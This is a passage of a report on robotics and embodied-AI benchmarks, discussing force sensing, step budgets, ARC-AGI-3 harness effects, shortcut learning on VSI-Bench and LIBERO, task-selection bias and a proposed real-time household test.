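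A test on a physical robot gives weaker evidence in the same direction. In *TacZero*, Tanaka (2026) had GPT-6 Astra insert a cylindrical peg. It succeeded in 15 of 20 trials with numerical touch readings and 10 of 20 without them. If the readings had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in five.

### Touch or fast reactions?

Force sensing can show the language model what is happening, and it can let automatic control adjust a movement before the model has time to respond. *Contact Harness* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separated these two uses in simulation. The robot arm normally gives way slightly when it meets resistance, like a spring, and software blocks movements that would push too hard. In one condition, the researchers kept this control but hid the force readings from GPT-6 Astra. In another, they gave the model the readings but made the arm stiff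 and removed the force limit.

| Task, 10 runs each | Full system | Readings hidden from the model | No fast force control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Wiping | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Writing | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Pivoting a box | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Total out of 40 | 38 | 33 | 25 |

Fast control mattered far more for insertion than the readings did. Part of its advantage may come from the scoring, because a run also failed if it exceeded a force limit. The readings still changed how the model inserted the peg. With them, seven of the eight successful insertions happened while the model was aligning the peg, whereas all seven successes without them needed a forced push at the end.

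On a real arm, the full system completed 136 of 150 insertions across 15 types of connector. GPT-6 Astra can therefore insert plugs, despite its earlier failures under direct control. Each trial began with the connector already in the gripper and the arm in front of the socket, which made the task easier in one way. The system also had detailed written instructions. Without them, its success rate in simulation fell from 95.0% to 42.5%.

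*ForceHarness* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gain on a real arm, from 2 successes in 60 attempts to 54. The version without force lacked both the force readings and the automatic routines that use them, so this comparison can't separate their effects. In a simulated version that did separate them, GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model, succeeded in 63% of attempts with neither, 77% with the routines and only brief reports of contact, and about 90% when it also received useful force measurements. The model read object positions as text in these simulations, so a poor camera view cannot explain the gains.

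In some of the real tasks, the model had no useful visual information. It had to sort three identical-looking bottles by weight and tell a soft object from a hard one in the same wrapping. It failed all 20 attempts without force data and succeeded in all 20 with it. For such tasks, the claim about senses is correct.

Having a sensor is not enough, however. In the simulated tests, π0.5 succeeded in 69 of 140 attempts without force readings and 67 with them, even though it had trained on demonstrations that included them. The real arm had no force sensor at its wrist, so Sun and colleagues estimated the force from the torques in its joints. This gave the model force estimates through software, with no change to the robot's body.

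## Is the cause the design of the benchmarks?

If benchmark design makes progress look slow, changing a test should raise the score of an unchanged system. Such changes have affected scores several times, but they have not always raised them. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on RoboDojo tripled when researchers let it take more steps, so the usual rules hid much of what it could do. VSI-Bench and LIBERO can instead overstate ability, because a model can score well on them by learning patterns that have little to do with spatial reasoning or robot skill.

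### Ten times as many steps

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* raised the step budget tenfold on 11 of its 12 benchmarks. An attempt that reached the normal limit continued from the same point, and anything the robot had dropped stayed where it was. In the table, the first column counts successes within the normal limit, and the second also includes later ones.

| Benchmark | Normal limit | Up to ten times the limit |
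|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo | 27.6% | 81.9% |
| Bench2Dex | 25.6% | 61.5% |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long | 82.2% | 98.9% |
| RoboLab | 57.1% | 69.2% |
| DexJoCo | 78.2% | 87.3% |
| LHPR-VLN | 25.4% | 28.9% |

Extra steps help because GPT-6 Astra often detects a failed action and tries something else. When it had trouble folding glasses in DexJoCo, it approached them from the side, lifted them slightly to test its grip, and finished after the normal limit. The largest gain on RoboDojo was in precision tasks, where success rose from 15.0% to 87.5%. The model plugged in a charger in all five attempts, although it had failed all 50 in the first RoboDojo tests, when it had no notes. The five attempts lasted 40 minutes on average, only 13 minutes longer than with the normal limit.

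Extra steps can't undo a spill, and on RoboDojo's task of pouring liquid into a cup, the model succeeded in three of five attempts with either step limit. It never stored the laptop and headphones, even though those attempts averaged nearly 19 hours and 138 million tokens. On LHPR-VLN, the navigation test with several destinations, it still lost track of its route. The researchers did not extend the step limit on BEHAVIOR because it was already long.

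The 81.9% cannot be fairly compared with other systems' scores. The best specialised policy on RoboDojo, Awomo-0.5, scored 29.6% with the normal limit, and the study did not test it with extra steps. With ten fresh, independent tries, it would succeed at least once 97% of the time (1 − 0.704¹⁰). Real tries are not independent, since a failed one can leave a mess, and specialised policies may also be worse at noticing failure. But only a test with equal limits could show how far ahead GPT-6 Astra is.

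The 27.6% comes from attempts in which GPT-6 Astra was allowed ten times the normal number of steps, which may have led it to work less quickly. This probably made little difference, because the model scored 29.7% in a separate test with the normal limit and its own notes. The 54.2% in the earlier comparison was higher because π0.5 proposed movements.

Step limits therefore explain part of the low scores in 2026, but they don't explain why progress had been slow before. In the first RoboDojo tests, GPT-6 Astra far outscored GPT-5.5 under the same limits. A limit can still hide a model's progress in recovering from mistakes, because the model gets no credit if it runs out of steps first.

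It is also debatable whether the normal limits are too strict. Even ten times RoboDojo's longest limit is less than 13 minutes of movement, and many owners of household robots would accept that. However, each failed try on a physical robot can damage something. The limits also exclude the time the model spends thinking.

### Two scores for the same model on ARC-AGI-3

The harness can matter as much as the step budget. The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player presses one of a few keys or selects a cell, then sees what changes, and must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Some games use simple ideas from physics, such as gravity and bouncing, but the game waits for each move and the controls require no skill. The results therefore provide evidence about how harnesses affect scores, but little about robots.

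The developers describe the scoring in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). They adapted it from SPL, the path-length measure used in navigation. If a skilled human tester needs h actions to complete a level and the model needs a, the model earns

(h/a)²,

with a cap slightly above the human level. Taking twice as many actions as the person earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. The foundation stops a model after five times the human number of actions. By then completing the level would earn at most 4%, so this limit hardly affects the score. RoboDojo's success rate has no such gradual decline, and a success one step after the limit counts for nothing.

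At least two of the ten people who tried each ARC-AGI-3 game completed it, while the best model in March 2026 scored 0.5%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
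| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every level of effort in the table, at about $17,000 to $19,000 per run compared with $26,000 to $48,000. The two headline scores come from different levels of effort, but when both runs use high effort, the harness accounts for a 45-point difference.

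The Provider Adapter is closer to how people would use the model, and OpenAI states that its changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. But OpenAI's launch table gives only the Provider Adapter score of 99.9%, next to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and mentions the changed settings in a footnote. If Claude Opus 5 used the Standard harness, it would be fairer to compare its score with the 62.7% that OpenAI's model scored on that harness.

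The foundation had planned in March to publish official scores without any special harness, because people can build their own knowledge of the games into a harness. A harness from Duke researchers raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0.0% to 97.1%, but its score on another game stayed at 0.0%. Preserving a model's own reasoning, by contrast, adds no strategy for particular games. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) also found clear benefits when agents improved their own harnesses automatically, but it used the 25 public games, which the foundation considers too easy and too exposed to measure progress.

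### Answering VSI-Bench without the video

VSI-Bench consists of questions about videos of rooms, but a model can learn to answer many of them without seeing the videos. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured this with Qwen2-7B, a language model that received only the text. They divided the questions into five parts, trained the model on the questions and correct answers in four, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every part. The model's average score rose from 24.7 to 42.7.

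The model had learned regularities in the answers. More than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". Dishwashers are all roughly the same size, so knowing an object's type is nearly enough to estimate its dimensions. Some objects also tend to come early or late in questions about order of appearance. Keeping all the questions about one room in the same part of the data reduced the gain by only about a point, so the model was not mainly memorising particular rooms.

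A model tested normally would not have seen any of the answers. But developers often train models on questions made from the same templates, which contain the same regularities. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, an open model, on 10,000 such questions about other rooms.

| LLaVA-Video-7B | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, with video | 36.7 | 57.1 | 20.4 |
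| VSI-Bench, without video | 25.9 | 44.7 | 18.8 |
| Repaired version, with video | 31.3 | 48.7 | 17.4 |
| Repaired version, without video | 20.3 | 32.0 | 11.7 |

On the original test, the model gained almost as much without the video as with it. It may have learned only the patterns, or it may also have learned to judge a room from the video, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Some of the large gains that other small models made on VSI-Bench after spatial training may also have come from learning patterns.

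The repaired version, VSI-Bench-Debiased, leaves out 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, mostly those easy to guess from answer statistics. Seeing the video raised the trained model's score by 12.4 points on the original test and 16.7 on the repaired one. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gain at 12.4, so the increase came from the choice of questions to remove. The repair is incomplete, because without the video the trained model still scores well above its untrained version. The filters also removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, which changes what the test measures. Brown and colleagues therefore present it as a separate test instead of a replacement.

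These shortcuts matter less for general models that have not trained on such questions. GPT-4o answered 34.0% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the video, not far above guessing. Shortcuts raise scores, so they can't explain why leading models scored only about 55% on VSI-Bench. If anything, some models understood the rooms less well than their scores implied.

### Policies that repeat what they practised

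Robot policies can also score well by learning patterns in the test. The LIBERO benchmark uses the same instructions, objects and goals for testing as for training, and moves the objects only slightly. The leading policies have scored above 90% on it since 2025. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the tasks more substantially to find out what the policies had learned.

In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, it closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. A policy could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but failed when a single instruction asked for both.

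Changing the appearance of objects or the wording of instructions often had little effect on scores. Zhou and colleagues point out that this apparent robustness is misleading, since a policy that makes little use of its instructions will perform about as well when they change. Moving the objects or changing the task was far more damaging and reduced some scores from over 90% to zero.

The later study of GPT-6 Astra used these two harder kinds of change. The table compares GPT-6 Astra's success rates within the normal limit to published results for π0.5.

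| Group of tasks | π0.5, changed task | π0.5, moved objects | GPT-6 Astra, changed task | GPT-6 Astra, moved objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Object | 1% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Goal | 2% | 38% | 99% | 100% |
| Long | 1% | 8% | 97% | 90% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 786 of 800 attempts, or 98.3%. With the tenfold step budget, it succeeded in 794, or 99.3%. The remaining failures were all in the longest tasks. One of these tasks was to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. With moved objects, the model succeeded in only three of ten attempts, and in seven with the larger budget.

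The 99.3% does not cover everything in LIBERO-PRO. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes an official procedure that also includes altered objects and reworded instructions, which are generally the easier changes. GPT-6 Astra also had notes from earlier practice in the simulator, though these did not include the test scenes or their coordinates. Its normal limit was generous, at 10,000 simulator steps or 100 decisions, whereas LIBERO-Long++ allows 600 or 800 steps. None of this comes close to explaining the difference from π0.5. For example, extra time alone will not help a policy that reaches for the place where an object used to be.

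LIBERO therefore made specialised policies look nearly complete, although they could do little beyond their training tasks. The benchmark also could not have shown the advance that followed.

### How the choice of tasks biases a measured rate

A benchmark can be fair to every system tested and still give a misleading impression of how fast the systems are improving, depending largely on how its designers chose the tasks.

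Some designers look for tasks that AI systems fail. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the ARC tests as "easy for humans, hard for AI", and METR notes that developers built some visual puzzles to be harder for AI systems than for people. The gap between people and machines is larger on such a test than on similar tasks overall, and it can also close faster.

Suppose a designer tests the best current model on 1,000 questions, and keeps only the 400 it gets wrong. That model scores zero on the finished benchmark. Another model that also answers 600 of the original questions correctly, but makes somewhat different mistakes, might get 100 of the 400 right and score 25%. A chart would show a sudden improvement, even though the second model did no better on the original questions. If the other 300 questions depend on a skill that no developer is working on, scores might then stay flat for years.

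ARC-AGI-3's designers chose games that people could complete and that random play almost never solved, rather than filtering questions in this way. Scores also rose from 0.5% to at least 62.7% in six months, which is too large an increase to be a by-product of selection. But developers can train their models for a well-known test, so models can improve faster on it than on similar unpublished tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers trained models for the two previous versions, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched the numbers in one puzzle to the colours that ARC uses, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

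METR considers it plausible that selection works in the opposite direction, with researchers creating benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon, since a test that every system fails for years is of little use. The average rate of progress across existing benchmarks would then be too high, because the slowest areas would be missing. METR also expects benchmarks to be easier than the corresponding real work, because their tasks are usually cheap to run and score, which lets developers use similar ones for reinforcement learning. METR does not know whether this gives models a fixed advantage on benchmarks or makes them improve faster on them.

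Robotics benchmarks usually supply demonstrations, so their designers tend to leave out the hardest tasks and choose ones that someone has already managed to do with the robot. If people cannot steer a robot through replacing a tap washer, a benchmark is unlikely to include that job. This would make progress on robot benchmarks look faster than progress on all the jobs people might want done.

The two kinds of selection could easily affect text and physical tests differently, but no one has measured how much. A low score on a puzzle built around AI failures is weak evidence that physical reasoning as a whole is behind. Because the slowest physical tasks may have no benchmark, correcting for selection would not necessarily reduce the difference in speed.

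### A test that does not wait for the model

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* proposes a different kind of benchmark for household robots, with tasks based on what people need, no demonstrations, and a clock that keeps running while the model thinks.

A goal such as "make breakfast" has many acceptable results, which a fixed success check handles badly. BEHAVIOR's bacon task does not require the robot to turn off the stove, and it counts burnt bacon as cooked. Bench2Dex's condiment-packing task is instead too strict, because the robot fails unless two of the bottles stand upright, a requirement that is not in the instruction.

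The proposed scoring would give partial credit according to how useful the result is and when it arrives. In the researchers' example, which uses illustrative numbers, toast earns 0.5, adding an egg raises the score to 0.8, and adding coffee raises it to the full 1.0. The resident leaves in 15 minutes, so breakfast keeps its full value until then and loses all of it by 30 minutes. The robot would also have unstated duties, such as closing the refrigerator within a minute of opening it. To check these, the judge has to watch the whole attempt, not only its final state.

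Without demonstrations, the robot would have to learn how an unfamiliar toaster or air fryer works by exploring, which would use up time like any other action. The simulator would keep running under the last command while the model computes its next one, so a pan would keep heating and a tap would keep filling the sink. The judge would keep watching for a few minutes after the robot reports that it has finished.

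The researchers tried out these ideas in the simulated apartment where GPT-6 Astra burned the egg. While moving a book to tidy a desk there, the model also knocked other things to the floor with the robot's arm and pushed the monitor out of place with its elbow. It opened the refrigerator to put away the milk, then started carrying fruit and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. The door was closed by the end, so a check of the final state would have missed the mistake.

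The other failures involved working out how things move. The robot held the refrigerator door open with one arm, but the door blocked its other arm from reaching the bacon. When it let go of the handle to reach inside, the door swung shut. It also kept pushing a tap that it needed to turn, and the sink overflowed.

These are selected examples and the researchers give no success rate, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. They are still informative because the same model succeeds almost every time on LIBERO-PRO, where it has notes and the simulator waits for it to act. But the apartment differs from LIBERO-PRO in many other ways, so the examples can't show how much time pressure contributes to the failures.

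A full benchmark of this kind would be difficult to build. An error in the simulated physics could look like a mistake by the robot, and automatic judges are not yet reliable. On assembly tasks that involve a lot of contact, the best judges that use images and language reach only 60% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The running clock also makes the score depend on the computers running the model. The same model could burn the breakfast on a busy server but not on a faster one. Advancing the clock by a fixed amount for each token the model produces would make the results repeatable, but they would no longer reflect how long a real household would have to wait.
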